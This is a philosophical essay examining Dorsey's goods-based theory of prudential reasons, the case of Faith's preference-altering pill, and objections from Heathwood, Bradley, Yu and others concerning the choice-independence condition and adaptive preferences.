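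Promises fit the argument unusually well, however. Keeping a promise meets an obligation, so making and keeping an extra one may be no better than never making it. Fehige thinks of preferences this way, but Dorsey doesn't accept his scoring. If the morality score measured how much suffering a person relieved, many people would think she had good reason to raise it as far as she could. The analogy is therefore most persuasive to someone who already thinks of a preference as a claim to be honoured, rather than of its satisfaction as a benefit worth creating.

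The remark that a score is only a number is a weaker objection to score-based reasons than it seems. A patient needn't care about the reading on a thermometer to have reason to care about her fever. Likewise, Faith may be indifferent to the number 10 and still have reason to care how well her life goes. A defender of score-based reasons can say that he always meant her well-being, which the number only represents.

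Brown compares Dorsey's view with one close to that defence, held by the philosopher Guy Fletcher, whose book *Dear Prudence* Brown reviews along with Dorsey's. Fletcher holds that prudential reasons are fundamentally about promoting a person's well-being. Brown's example is the film *1917*, which he wishes he had never watched. On Fletcher's view, Brown had a reason not to watch it because he would have been better off, while on Dorsey's view the reason was that he would have been happier, assuming that happiness is good for him. Fletcher assumes his view without argument, and Brown credits Dorsey with at least defending his.

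But Brown thinks both of them overlook a possibility, which he draws from Stephen Darwall's theory of well-being. Darwall holds that something is good for a person if and only if there is reason to want it for her insofar as one cares about her. On this view, reasons explain why things are good for people, so neither a score nor a list of goods has to explain the reasons.

Brown doesn't apply this to Faith, and it isn't obvious what it would imply about her. Someone who cared about her might want her to achieve her ambition, or might be happy with either career as long as she ended up doing what she loved. Still, if Darwall's approach is viable, an argument against Scoreism doesn't by itself establish Goodsism.

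Brown traces the oversight to an assumption that Fletcher and Dorsey share, that prudence is an independent standpoint with its own standards. One could instead think that there is only one set of practical reasons, some of which concern a person's own good. What Faith prudentially ought to do might then be what she ought to do if only the reasons concerning her own good applied. The question about the pill would remain, but it would be about her reasons in general, and we would have less cause to expect a special system of prudential requirements to answer it.

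### Heathwood's goods-based theory

Heathwood is a surprising ally on one point. He describes himself as "probably a Scoreist in spirit", yet he agrees that welfare scores aren't exactly what give people reasons. The good things that an act would bring about do that. He calls his alternative the Standard View of Prudence:

- A person has a prudential reason to do something just in case it would bring about something good for her.
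- The reason is as strong as the good is large.

Suppose becoming an astronaut would bring Faith two goods, worth 6 and 4, and the rest of her life contains goods worth 50 whatever she does. On Scoreism, she has a single reason of strength 60 to sit the tests. On the Standard View, she has two reasons, of strengths 6 and 4, and the 50 doesn't count because the tests don't bring those goods about. The two views differ about where her reasons come from, but they will rank her options in the same order, because the difference between two lives' scores comes only from the goods they don't share.

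The Standard View therefore yields the tie that Dorsey wanted to avoid. On both the object view and the combo view, each option would bring Faith something that is good for her when she has it, with a value of 10.

The earlier table did not show that goods-based reasons and the object view favoured the tests only because we used the preference ordering Faith has before taking the pill. The next table shows how much the result depends on which ordering we use. It assumes the object view, ignores the 50 points that are the same in both lives, and includes the pill that would produce a stronger preference.

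| How strong her reasons are | Tests | Pill, new preference of strength 10 | Pill, new preference of strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoreism | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Standard View | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Goodsism, using her present ordering | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Goodsism, using her ordering after the pill | 0 | 10 | 12 |

Heathwood concludes that the result Dorsey wants doesn't come from his theory being goods-based. This seems right, and it also weakens Dorsey's answer to the charge that his theory is ad hoc. The Standard View preserves the link between value and reasons just as well as Goodsism does, and it doesn't treat scores as valuable in themselves. Dorsey's independent support therefore backs something Heathwood already believes, and it gives no reason to ignore the ordering Faith would have after the pill.

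Dorsey also can't say that only present orderings count, because he thinks the film-goer who will want a house at fifty has a prudential reason to save for it, even though the house isn't on his present ordering. But counting future orderings would also bring in being a pilot, which will be on Faith's future orderings if she takes the pill. Dorsey needs a principle that includes the film-goer's later preference and excludes Faith's. He offers the choice-independence condition, on which a fact can support an act only if it would be a reason whether or not the person performs the act.

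## Whether an act can create the reasons that support it

Dorsey needs the choice-independence condition because of an objection he reports from Ben Bradley. If later preference orderings count, taking the pill would give Faith an excellent reason for having taken it, because she would then spend decades wanting most to be a pilot. Sitting the tests would justify itself in the same way, because she would spend decades wanting to be in space. Taking the pill could therefore hardly be a mistake.

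Dorsey replies that an act can't support itself in this way. Faith will want to be a pilot only if she takes the pill, so the prospect of being one can't count in favour of taking it.

### What the condition rules out

The condition allows an act to bring about the good thing that supports it, but not whatever makes that thing a reason. On the preference theory, the thing is a reason because the person wants it. Faith will become an astronaut only if she sits the tests, but she wants to be one before she decides whether to sit them, so becoming one can be a reason to sit them. If the condition also ruled out the good things that acts bring about, people would have almost no reasons.

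Dorsey takes the idea from Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism*. If reasons are timeless, as Nagel held, people could create reasons for almost anything by making sure they would have those reasons later. Nagel therefore included an independence clause, which lets a later reason support an earlier act only if it would be a reason whether or not the person performed that act.

Dorsey's condition excludes a future preference only if the person's present choice determines whether he will have it. The film-goer will want the house whether or not he saves for it, so his later preference counts and gives him a reason to save. Excluding every future fact would be a simpler way to deal with Faith, but Dorsey uses a weaker condition to preserve the film-goer's reason to save.

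### Heathwood's three formulations

Heathwood tries to work out which theory this gives Dorsey. He starts from the core of Goodsism and considers three accounts of which orderings are relevant.

- Time-of-Action Goodsism counts only the ordering she has when she acts.
- Temporally Neutral Goodsism counts every ordering she has, has had or will have. A reason is stronger the more orderings the thing appears on and the higher it ranks on them.
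- Temporally Neutral Choice-Independent Goodsism also counts orderings from all times, but only those on which the thing would appear whether or not she performed the act.

Suppose again that Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for 15 years and has 35 years left. Suppose also that each year she wants a career adds 10 to the strength of her reason for it. The time-of-action version uses only one preference ordering, so its total is 10.

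| Version of Goodsism | Her reasons if she in fact sits the tests | Her reasons if she in fact takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Time-of-action | Tests 10, pill 0 | Tests 10, pill 0 |
| Temporally neutral | Tests 500, pill 0 | Tests 150, pill 350 |
| Temporally neutral and choice-independent | Tests 150, pill 0 | Tests 150, pill 0 |

The time-of-action version favours the tests, but it gives the film-goer no reason to save. The temporally neutral version produces the result Bradley described. Heathwood concludes that Dorsey must hold the choice-independent version, which favours the tests whatever Faith does, and notes that Eden Lin interprets Dorsey similarly.

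The figure of 150 counts only what she has wanted up to now and leaves out the years she would spend in space. She will go on wanting to be an astronaut only if she refuses the pill, so those later preferences depend on her choice just as much as the pilot's do, and the condition excludes both. Dorsey meant his theory to treat all times alike, and it does in the film-goer's case. But when a choice will determine everything a person later wants, the theory judges that choice by her past and present preferences alone.

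This can make an ambition count for less merely because someone has invented a way to remove it. Suppose Faith's air base is by the sea, and she has always liked living there and always will, with a strength of 4, whatever she decides. If no pill existed and she had to choose between sitting the tests and staying where she is, her ambition would last all her life either way. It would count for 50 × 10 = 500 and the sea for 50 × 4 = 200, so she should sit the tests. If her alternative to the tests is instead to stay and take the pill, the ambition counts for only 150, while the sea still counts for 200. On the choice-independent version, she should then take the pill, although she wants to go into space far more than she wants to live by the sea.

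Dorsey could avoid this by giving up the idea that a reason gets stronger as more orderings support it. Heathwood included that idea because Dorsey holds that orderings at other times matter as much as the present one, so a replacement would have to respect that claim in another way. It couldn't simply restore Faith's later years of wanting to be an astronaut, because the same rule would restore the pilot's.

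### Acts whose status depends on whether they happen

Normative invariance, a more general principle in moral philosophy, seems to support Dorsey. Under this principle, whether an act is right, wrong or obligatory must not depend on whether the person performs it. In *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, Gustafsson (2019) gives a strong version that he credits to Erik Carlson, in which an act's status must not depend on which available act the person performs. John Broome finds it "quite implausible that what one ought to do depends on what one does".

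Temporally Neutral Goodsism violates normative invariance in Faith's case. On this view, she ought to take the pill if she takes it, but taking it would be a mistake if she doesn't. Normative invariance neither entails the choice-independence condition nor is entailed by it, so it cannot replace that condition.

Prudential neutrality shows that a theory can satisfy invariance and still violate Dorsey's condition. On score-based reasons, Faith would have a score of 10 if she took the pill, and this is true even if she never takes it. Both options are therefore permissible whatever she does, as invariance requires. But the pill scores 10 only because she would come to want to be a pilot, and she would want this only if she took it. So Bradley's objection is a problem for a theory that counts all her actual orderings, but not for the neutral verdict that Dorsey is trying to refute. To refute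 it, he needs the stronger claim that a preference can't support the act that would create it, even when the act's status is the same whether or not it is performed.

A theory can satisfy Dorsey's condition and still violate invariance, because the condition restricts what may count as a reason but not how much it counts. In the example of the air base by the sea, Faith's ambition and her liking for the sea are both reasons whatever she does. A theorist might let the ambition count for more the longer it actually lasts. If she sits the tests, it lasts all her life and outweighs her liking for the sea by 500 to 200, so sitting them is right. If she takes the pill, it ends today and is outweighed by 200 to 150, so taking the pill is right. Her choice therefore changes which act is right, even though it doesn't change what her reasons are.

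Heathwood's choice-independent version closes this gap by holding the strength of her reasons constant as well. His version secures invariance when there are just two options and their status depends only on the reasons for each. With a third option, this is less clear, because "whether or not she takes the pill" doesn't specify what she would do instead. Her later preferences might be the same as if she had taken the pill on one alternative, but different on the other. Dorsey would have to require that the preference exist whichever option she took.

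### Whether self-support is a fault

Another difficulty for the appeal to invariance is that many philosophers who have studied the principle reject it. In *Violations of Normative Invariance* (2007), Krister Bykvist admits that it seems paradoxical for an act's status to depend on whether anyone performs it, but argues that this isn't paradoxical in itself. In *Damned If You Do; Damned If You Don’t!* (2008), Howard-Snyder offers five counterexamples and concludes that the principle is false, and that a version modified to avoid them would have no interest or power left.

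Even objective act consequentialism, a very familiar moral theory, seems to violate it. On this theory, an act is right if no available alternative would have a better outcome. Gustafsson imagines a selfish man who will choose investment banking over voluntary work. He will do little good with his money, so banking has a value of 1. Voluntary work would do more good and has a value of 2, so he acts wrongly in becoming a banker. But he would have chosen voluntary work only if he had been less selfish, and a less selfish man would have done more good as a banker than as a volunteer, which gives banking a value of 3. So if he had become a volunteer, that would also have been wrong. This conclusion relies on a contestable view of how he would have been different if he had chosen differently.

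Gustafsson thinks we should worry when a theory leaves a person no way to comply with it. Failures of invariance needn't matter much as long as there is always some act that wouldn't be wrong if the person performed it. Temporally Neutral Goodsism passes this test in Faith's case, since she complies with it whatever she does.

The theory does much worse in an example from Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). You are deciding whether to marry, and you know that you will prefer being single if you marry and being married if you stay single. If the later preferences outweigh the present one, each choice is imprudent once you have made it, whereas each of Faith's choices supports itself.

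Spencer argues in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* that we should treat these two patterns differently. An act can be permissible only because the person performs it, but it can't be permissible only because she doesn't, since she could never use such a permission. He explains this difference with a principle he calls Stability, according to which whatever makes an act permissible would still hold if she performed it.

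Dorsey's condition requires the reasons for an act to hold both if the agent performs it and if she doesn't. Taking the pill meets the first requirement, because Faith will then want to be a pilot. It fails only the second, which Spencer deliberately leaves out. One of his cases for leaving it out involves someone who can adopt either of two children and would improve the second child's life slightly more. If parents may favour their own child over a stranger's, she may give the smaller benefit to the first child once that child is hers. So adopting the first child is permissible, but only if she does it.

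In another of his examples, which concerns prudence, a woman will come to prefer Glad City to Town if she moves to Glad City, but will be indifferent between them if she moves to Town. Judged by the preferences she will actually have, Glad City is permissible whatever she does, and Town is permissible only if she moves there. Spencer admits that each of his examples can be resisted. In the adoption case, one could say that the adopter ought to adopt the second child and merely acquires a new duty to the first if she doesn't. Still, the examples are ordinary enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks self-support is always illegitimate.

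Dorsey could argue instead that a self-supporting theory is useless to someone trying to decide what to do. In a passage that Spencer quotes, Bykvist says that to find out whether an act is right, a person would first have to know whether she was going to perform it, and once she knew that, she would have nothing left to deliberate about. Spencer replies that she can still rule out every act that would be wrong if she performed it. If more than one act is left, she just has to pick, like the donkey between two equally good bales of hay.

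Applied to Faith, this reply is enough for Dorsey's case against Temporally Neutral Goodsism, but not for a case against neutrality. Neither the tests nor the pill would be wrong if she chose it, so she can't rule out either and has to pick. While she is deciding, Temporally Neutral Goodsism helps her exactly as much as prudential neutrality would. So the temporally neutral version can't satisfy anyone who believes the pill is a mistake, even if there is nothing wrong with acts that support themselves.

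The choice-independence condition gives definite advice, but it has to ignore any regret that depends on the choice. Suppose that marrying would lead to a bitter regret of strength 10, and staying single to a mild one of strength 2. Both regrets depend on the choice, so neither counts. If you now slightly prefer to marry, and have no other relevant wishes, the condition implies that you should marry. This seems poor advice for your own well-being. *Prudence for Changing Selves* suggests a better treatment, on which it is irrelevant how you would have felt about a life you never led. You would then compare how you would feel about being married if you married with how you would feel about being single if you stayed single, and choose the milder regret. But the same comparison brings back the tie between Faith's two careers.

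### The philosopher who will become a surfer

Under Dorsey's condition, whether a preference gives someone a reason can depend on when he is choosing, and Dorsey accepts this in a case about a future pill. At time t10, a philosopher will take a pill that makes him want to be a surfer instead. Much earlier, at t1, he has to make a decision that will affect how well his surfing goes. We can imagine that he is deciding whether to save for a house near a good beach. He will want to surf after t10 whether or not he saves, so at t1 this later preference gives him a reason to save. At t10, when he is deciding whether to take the pill, the same preference depends on his decision, so it gives him no reason to take it.

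A fact often counts towards one decision and not another, because one decision assumes something that the other has yet to settle. Someone whose employer is certain to send her to Lisbon next year has a good reason to learn Portuguese, since it will be useful to her there. If she were still deciding whether to accept the posting, that usefulness would not be a reason to accept. A theory of reasons can allow for this without contradiction.

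But what happens at t10 is also the philosopher's decision, and on Dorsey's theory he will presumably decide badly, since he will give up the career he wants for one he has no reason to want. At t1 he is therefore preparing for the results of his own mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* covers a wider dispute about such cases. Actualists think that facts about what a person would freely do later affect what she ought to do now, and possibilists think they don't. Dorsey's verdict at t1 fits the actualist side, and it seems right if nothing the philosopher does at t1 will affect what he does at t10. If he could throw the pill away at t1, the preference for surfing would depend on what he did then, so it wouldn't count in that decision either. He should presumably throw the pill away and forget about the beach.

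Assigning strengths to his preferences makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose that years of surfing will satisfy a preference of strength 10, but only if he lives near the beach. Getting the house at t1 means giving up some philosophy that is worth 4 to him, and the philosophy he has left at t10 is also worth 4. On Dorsey's theory, he should get the house at t1 but refuse the pill at t10, because by then the surfing counts for nothing. Yet at both times he would be giving up philosophy worth 4 for the same years of surfing.

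Fehige's antifrustrationism, on which satisfying a preference prevents frustration but adds no benefit, would explain the difference. At t1 the philosopher will acquire the preference whatever he does, so he had better set aside the means to satisfy it. At t10 he can avoid acquiring it. Dorsey, however, counts the years of surfing as a real benefit, which would make the philosopher better off than he would have been without the pill. If that benefit is worth saving for at t1, it's hard to see why it should be worth nothing at t10. The case is therefore logically acceptable, but it fits badly with Dorsey's own account of what makes people well off.

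### Thinking for longer

Heathwood accepts the condition for the sake of argument and looks for other choices it would rule out. His variant of the Faith case has no pill. Faith wants to become an astronaut and can do so. But if she thought about the decision a little longer, she would change her mind, choose to remain a pilot, and go on preferring that.

As before, one option gives Faith what she now wants, and the other leads her to want something else, which she then gets. If taking the pill is a prudential mistake because she would want to be a pilot only after taking it, then thinking for longer is a mistake too, because she would want to be a pilot only after thinking. Yet people usually regard taking time over a big decision as a model of prudence. Heathwood's argument requires only the weaker claim that Faith has no more reason to decide at once than to keep thinking, whereas the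 choice-independent version of Goodsism implies that she has more reason to decide at once.

An obvious reply is that further thought might show Faith something she had missed. This reply works well on theories that count only the preferences a person would have under ideal conditions. If full reflection would lead her to prefer being a pilot, her ordering already includes that preference before she has reflected. What she would want on reflection doesn't depend on whether she reflects, so the condition is satisfied and she may think for as long as she likes.

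Heathwood blocks this reply by adding that Faith already has all the relevant information and can fully imagine both lives, so more thought wouldn't improve her understanding. Being a pilot would just come to appeal to her. One may doubt that reflection ever works like this, since things often come to appeal to us because we notice something about them. But Dorsey can't easily object to the stipulation, because he made a similar one when he supposed that Faith met every ideal condition both before and after taking the pill.

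A second example removes other features of Faith's story that might affect our judgement. Riesen has to paint his new house, and local rules allow only white or grey. The two paints cost the same and last equally well, neither colour is objectively better, and he has never had any wish about the colour of a future house. He thinks it over, imagines both colours vividly, and finds that he prefers white. If he thought for longer, he would come to prefer grey and choose it. He knows that whichever colour he picks, he will be glad of it and prefer it for the rest of his life. Thinking for longer would not be unpleasant or take up time he could use better.

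Riesen wants white now, so a white house is on his present ordering whatever he does. He will want grey only if he goes on thinking, so the grey house can't count in favour of thinking further. Dorsey's theory therefore implies that he should choose white at once and that thinking further would be a mistake. Heathwood finds this implausible. He says that it doesn't matter, as far as prudence is concerned, what Riesen does. He takes this judgement to be better evidence than the intuition about Faith, because the example contains less that could distort our reaction.

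Dorsey could reply that the mistake is real but tiny. On the choice-independent version, a reason gets stronger the longer the person has wanted the thing, and Riesen has wanted a white house for only a few minutes. We could easily overlook a reason that weak when we judge that it doesn't matter what he does. This is a fair point about Riesen, but it makes Dorsey's view of Faith harder to defend. Dorsey thinks the pill would be a mistake for Faith even if she had first wanted to be an astronaut on the day of her decision. But if wanting a white house for a few minutes gives Riesen almost no reason to choose one, wanting to go into space for a few minutes gives Faith not much more reason to go, even if she wants it intensely.

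Heathwood wrote his essay for a *Res Philosophica* symposium on Dorsey's book, and he ends by asking Dorsey to show him where his reasoning goes wrong. The comparison between reflection and the pill is the natural place to look for a mistake, since most people would say that these are very different ways to change one's mind. But Dorsey's theory doesn't mention how a new preference comes about, so he would have to use the difference without appealing to that, and it is unclear whether he can.

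Dorsey might point to the two people's different aims. Faith takes the pill to change what she wants, whereas Riesen keeps thinking in order to decide, and may have no idea that he will end up preferring grey. This difference affects how we judge them as people. But on Dorsey's theory, reasons come from the goods that an act would bring about, and those are the same whatever the person's aim. The difference would also disappear if Riesen learned that ten more minutes of thought would lead him to prefer grey, and kept thinking for that purpose. Continuing to think still wouldn't seem to be a mistake.

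A more promising suggestion is that a preference gives reasons only if it would survive further thought. In Dorsey's version of the story, we can suppose that Faith's ambition would survive any amount of thought. Riesen's liking for white would not last another ten minutes, so it never gave him a reason to stop thinking. The same goes for Faith's ambition in the variant without a pill. This test concerns the preference she has now, not the history of the one she would acquire, and it gives the answers most people would want in all three cases.

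But Faith would lose her ambition if she took the pill. To use the test, Dorsey has to explain why a preference loses its authority if thinking would remove it, but not if a pill would. The explanation is easy when thinking brings new information or corrects an error, but in Heathwood's cases it does neither. The only difference left seems to be how the new preference comes about, though that may well be important. Someone who thinks her way to a new preference changes her own mind, while the pill changes it for her.

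Dorsey could add it to his theory, but only for decisions about whether to acquire a preference, because he accepts that the contented pilot would be just as well off as the astronaut. But the theory would then let Faith count a preference that more thinking would give her, even though she would have it only if she chose to think. The objection to the pill would be that it bypasses her judgement, and the choice-independence condition would play no part.

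## Cases in which changing a preference looks wise

Any rule that stops the pilot's preference from supporting Faith's pill will also apply to preferences that people would be much better off acquiring. Yu takes Dorsey to imply that nobody ever has a prudential reason to change her prudential ordering, even when the change would raise her welfare score.

This claim is slightly too strong, since an offer of money would give Faith a reason to take the pill. Dorsey only has to deny that the goods a new preference would create count in favor of acquiring it. How implausible this denial is depends on what else the person wants.

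### An ambition that cannot succeed

Dorsey himself considers a man who wants to be a linebacker in American football but whose talent is for accountancy. Suppose his preference for playing professionally has a strength of 10, and no team will ever take him. If he keeps this preference, he scores −10. If he came to want a career in accountancy just as much, he would score 10. But accountancy isn't in his present preference ordering, so it seems he has no reason to change.

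Dorsey replies that people usually also want to be happy. Suppose the man wants happiness with a strength of 6 and will be happy only if he stops longing for football. Changing his preference would then bring about something worth 6 on his present ordering, while keeping it would bring about nothing, because the place in the team is out of reach. His happiness therefore gives him a goods-based reason to change his preference, just as the money gave Faith one.

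Dorsey also discusses a sprinter who could come to love shuffleboard, and the reply to this case depends more on the details. If she can still win races, and wants to with a strength of 10, switching would mean giving up something she could have. Her wish to be happy favours shuffleboard only if she would be happier playing it, and that gain must matter more to her than the races do.

Yu's untalented violinist resembles the linebacker. He would rather be a violinist than an engineer, but if he pursued the violin he would have very low self-esteem and struggle to earn a living. As an engineer he would be happy and able to support himself. Yu concludes that the violinist has some prudential reason to replace his ambition. Dorsey can agree, since the violinist presumably already wants happiness and a decent income. Even if he is too young to care about money, at forty he will want to be able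 to pay his bills, whichever career he tries. That later preference doesn't depend on his choice, so on Dorsey's view it counts now, like the film-goer's preference for a house.

### Wanting to lose a preference

People can also have preferences about their own preferences. The linebacker may be sick of longing for football and wish that he could stop. A pill that removed the longing would then satisfy one of his present preferences. Dorsey can therefore accept that people sometimes have reason to change their preferences for the sake of the change, as long as they already want to change.

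This helps with Yu's example of a man who strongly wants to be taller. Nothing can change his height, but he would be much better off if he wanted to be the height he is. Yu thinks such cases, in which the existing preference can't be satisfied, may be the most compelling evidence against Dorsey.

Suppose the man's preference for a different height has a strength of 6. He scores −6 if he keeps it, 0 if he loses it, and 6 if he comes to want his actual height just as much. Half of the improvement, from −6 to 0, comes from ending his frustration. Fehige would count that half as a gain, although he thinks satisfied preferences add nothing. One could therefore agree that the man should change without accepting that a new satisfied preference is worth creating.

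On the object view, which Dorsey needs for his verdict about Faith, even the relief is hard to explain. The man's height is bad for him because he wants to be taller. A pill that stopped him wanting this would leave his height unchanged and only stop it being bad for him, much as Faith's pill only makes it good to be a pilot. On the combo view, the bad thing is wanting to be taller while not being taller, and the pill would get rid of that.

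A man who minds his height this much probably also wants to be happier, or wishes he could stop minding. Dorsey can use either preference to explain why the man should change how he feels about his height. If we stipulate that the man has neither, and that his frustrated preference never makes him unhappy, it's much less obvious that he ought to do anything about it.

Preferences about preferences can also count against a change. If the linebacker were proud of never giving up, he would have a reason to keep longing for a place on the team. Dorsey may accept this, since on his theory a person's reasons depend on what she cares about. But then two men with the same hopeless ambition and the same prospects as accountants can have opposite reasons.

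### An untried dish

Yu's third case involves a man who has never eaten Burmese food. He likes Japanese food and now prefers it, but if he tried Burmese food, he would come to strongly prefer that. Yu thinks the man has at least some prudential reason to try it. He can easily get what he now wants, so Dorsey can't say that he would lose nothing by changing, as he could about the linebacker.

Suppose the diner now wants Japanese food with a strength of 3 and Burmese food with a strength of 1, but his desire for Burmese food would rise to 9 once he had tried it. He ranks Japanese food higher before the meal and would rank Burmese food higher afterwards, so his rankings conflict about which is better for him. Yu borrows Bykvist's solution, which is to compare how much the diner would want each food when he had it. By that measure Burmese food is better for him, by 9 to 3. This comparison doesn't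 use his rankings, in line with the lesson in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that a person's preferences between two lives don't determine which is better for her.

Dorsey can recommend the Burmese restaurant in two ways. First, most people choose dinner partly for pleasure, so if the diner would enjoy Burmese food more, his existing desire for pleasure gives him a reason to try it. Second, if only fully informed preferences count, Burmese food may already rank high among his, so eating it would not change the preferences that count.

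Neither answer covers an acquired taste that brings no extra pleasure. But it's hard to imagine someone who comes to love a dish yet enjoys it no more than before, and our judgement about the diner may well rest on the pleasure. In a better test, one change would clearly be preferable, but no present preference could explain why.

### Cure for Depression

Heathwood offers a case that comes close to this. Steven has major depression, and either of two drugs would cure him fully and permanently. Each has one side effect. Drug C would make him prefer cold weather to warm, and Drug W would make him prefer warm weather to cold. He lives in Fargo, North Dakota, which has a cold climate, and will spend the rest of his life there whichever drug he takes.

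Because he is depressed, Steven doesn't care what kind of weather he lives in or what kind he prefers. Heathwood adds that he doesn't even care whether he will later live in a climate he would then prefer. It still seems clear that he should take Drug C, because everything else is equal and only Drug C would make him like the weather he is going to get.

If the new preference would have a strength of 2, it adds 2 to Steven's score with Drug C and subtracts 2 with Drug W. But cold weather isn't on his present ordering, and it will be on his later ones only if he takes Drug C, so the choice-independence condition stops it from counting in favour of that drug. Dorsey's theory therefore seems to imply that it doesn't matter which drug Steven takes, even though their scores are unequal. Dorsey had rejected claim 3 to avoid a tie between two options with equal scores.

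Preferences about preferences can't help, because Heathwood has stipulated that Steven has none that bear on the weather. Steven presumably wants to feel better, though, and he might feel slightly better in Fargo if he liked the cold. To rule out this appeal to happiness, we have to suppose that he is equally indifferent to that small difference in his future happiness. This is believable in someone with severe depression. Tully goes much further in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, arguing that depression can leave people without any desires.

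Dorsey could instead look to what Steven will want after he recovers. Most people want to live somewhere with weather they like. If Steven will want this after either drug, the preference doesn't depend on which one he takes, and only Drug C would satisfy it. This seems a good answer to the case as Heathwood tells it. But Heathwood could add that the recovered Steven will want the cold, or the warmth, and have no separate wish for the weather to suit him. People who like snow can simply like snow. Drug C would still seem the better choice, and Dorsey would again have nothing on a relevant ordering to explain why. (He answered Heathwood's essay in *Response to Heathwood and Bradley* (2024).)

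The problem gets worse if we take away more of Steven's preferences. Suppose his illness has left him wanting nothing, not even relief, and he must choose between one of the drugs and no treatment. After recovering he would want friends, work and much else, but only because he had taken the drug, so the condition would exclude all of these preferences. His preferences from before he fell ill might still support treatment, since Dorsey counts past preferences too. But someone who had been ill since childhood might have no such preferences, and he seems to have at least as good a reason to be cured.

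### Letting welfare scores count as well

Dorsey's remaining reply is that some prudential reasons come from welfare scores and others from goods. This reply doesn't require Steven to care about anything now, because his score would be higher with Drug C either way. This mixed view has two forms, which give quite different advice.

In one form, goods decide unless one option's score exceeds the other's by more than a margin m. It is then prudent for Faith to take the pill if the preference it produces would have a strength s greater than 10 + m. If m is 5, she should sit the tests when s is 12 and take the pill when s is 20. Steven's drugs differ by only 4, which is less than m, so he still gets no advice. Letting scores break ties between goods would give him an answer. Setting m at 0 would too, but then any preference stronger than 10 would make the pill the better choice for Faith.

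In the other form, scores always provide reasons, but weak ones. Let G be the strength of the goods-based reasons for an option, W the welfare score it would produce, and k a number between 0 and 1. Then the total strength of a person's reasons for the option is

R = G + k × W

If we ignore Faith's past preferences, R(tests) = 10 + 10k and R(pill) = ks, where s is the strength of the new preference. R(pill) is greater when s > 10 + 10/k. If k is 0.1, s would have to be more than 110. Steven's reasons favour Drug C by 4k, so even a tiny positive value of k gives him the right answer.

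| Choice | Strength of goods-based reasons | Welfare scores | Scores override, m = 5 | Scores as weak reasons, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests or pill, new preference of strength 12 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 12 | Tests | Tests, by 11 to 1.2 |
| Tests or pill, new preference of strength 20 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 20 | Pill | Tests, by 11 to 2 |
| Tests or pill, new preference of strength 200 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 200 | Pill | Pill, by 20 to 11 |
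| Japanese or Burmese food | 3 and 1 | 3 and 9 | Burmese | Japanese, by 3.3 to 1.9 |
| Drug W or Drug C | 0 and 0 | −2 and 2 | No verdict | Drug C, by 0.2 to −0.2 |

The diner's result counts less against the weak form than it seems to. Yu claims only that the diner has some reason to try Burmese food, and his higher score gives him one, though it isn't strong enough to settle what he should do.

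The override is harder to accept when someone would give up attachments. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, discusses a pill that would increase Arneson's lifetime well-being by changing what he cares about. He loves Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and his life would be very satisfying without the pill. If that life would score 90 and the pill would raise it to 96, then under the override with a margin of 5, he should take it. A larger margin would protect him, but it would also leave more people with hopeless ambitions. Perhaps scores should override goods only when a person's life would otherwise go badly. Then the violinist could change and Arneson could stay as he is, but the rule would need to specify how bad a life must be.

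The weak form protects Arneson much better, but it is equivalent to Pettigrew's weighted average. Suppose G values each option by Faith's present preferences, and W values it by the preferences she would have while living with the result. Dividing R by 1 + k doesn't change which option ranks highest, and it gives an average in which her present preferences have weight 1/(1 + k) and her later ones have the rest. If k is 0.1, the weight on her present preferences is about 0.91. A strong enough new preference would again justify the pill, so Dorsey would lose one advantage over Pettigrew.

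He would also have to give up much of his case against claim 3, because welfare scores would now give people reasons. Faith would have a reason of strength 10k to take the original pill. Taking it would still be a mistake, but the satisfactions it creates would count for something.

Dorsey's unmodified theory and the mixed view have the same implications for someone who already cares, to degree k, about satisfying whatever preferences she comes to have. The mixed view may therefore change little for most people. It matters for someone like Steven because it gives him a reason unrelated to what he now wants, which is an odd addition to a theory designed to start from what people want.

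### Sour grapes

When people stop wanting what they can't have, philosophers often call the new preferences adaptive. The usual example is the fable's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster argued that such preferences are suspect because they form without the person's awareness. He contrasted this with deliberately shaping one's own character.

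Elster distinguishes deliberate changes of preference from unintended ones. A linebacker might set out to take an interest in accountancy, or he might come to believe, the week after his last rejection, that he has always despised football. This distinction doesn't count against the pill, because Faith would know exactly what she was doing, and her change would be respectable if deliberate change is.

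Luc Bovens replied to Elster in 1992 that a new preference should be judged by whether it fits the person's reasons. A man who now looks down on football, but still admires everything that made him want to play it, has changed his preference but kept the reasons for his old one. This is a fault in the attitudes he ends up with, however they came about. A pill that also changed Faith's reasons would avoid this fault.

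*The Desire Machine* examines a broader version of this idea, that a change of desire is rational if it makes a person's desires more coherent. Coherence requires, among other things, that she not want what she knows to be impossible. By that requirement, Yu's short man should change his desire even if he didn't care about being happier. The coherence test also seems to rule out the machine of the title, which, like Zinke's, makes people want whatever happens, because the new desires would not coherently extend the old ones.

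The paper nevertheless rejects the test. Few adults have desires that coherently extend those they had at five, but growing up wasn't irrational. A person with no desires is also coherent, yet it would be better for him to acquire some. The case of treating Steven raises much the same difficulty. At most, coherence could show that someone shouldn't enter the machine. She would still have a higher welfare score inside it, so the test would separate prudence from well-being, just as Dorsey's theory does.

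*The Desire Machine* proposes instead that satisfying a desire contributes more to a person's well-being the more fitting the desire is, meaning the more desirable its object is for that person. Someone in the machine would want every injustice that occurs, and satisfying those desires would do her little or no good. This view concerns results, and it gives up the idea that a person's good depends only on what she happens to want. It also makes Faith's options equally good, unless flying aeroplanes is less desirable than flying spacecraft.

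Dorsey concentrates on results partly because he thinks that whether a preference is adaptive makes no difference in itself, as he argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017). Elizabeth Barnes urges caution for a practical reason, since outsiders too easily use the idea of adaptation to dismiss disabled people who say that their lives go well.

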